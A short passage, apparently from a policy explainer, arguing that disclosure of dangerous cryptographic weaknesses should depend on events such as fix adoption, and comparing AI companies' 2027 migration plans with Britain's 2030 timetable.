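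A fixed date works less well for dangerous information, because repairs may take longer than expected. Disclosure could instead depend on an event, such as most users having installed a fix, and someone independent could decide whether it has happened. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to safer cryptography in the first half of 2027, but that may be too early to name the affected algorithms. Britain's timetable gives even its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030, so many organisations could still be using those algorithms after the companies have stopped.
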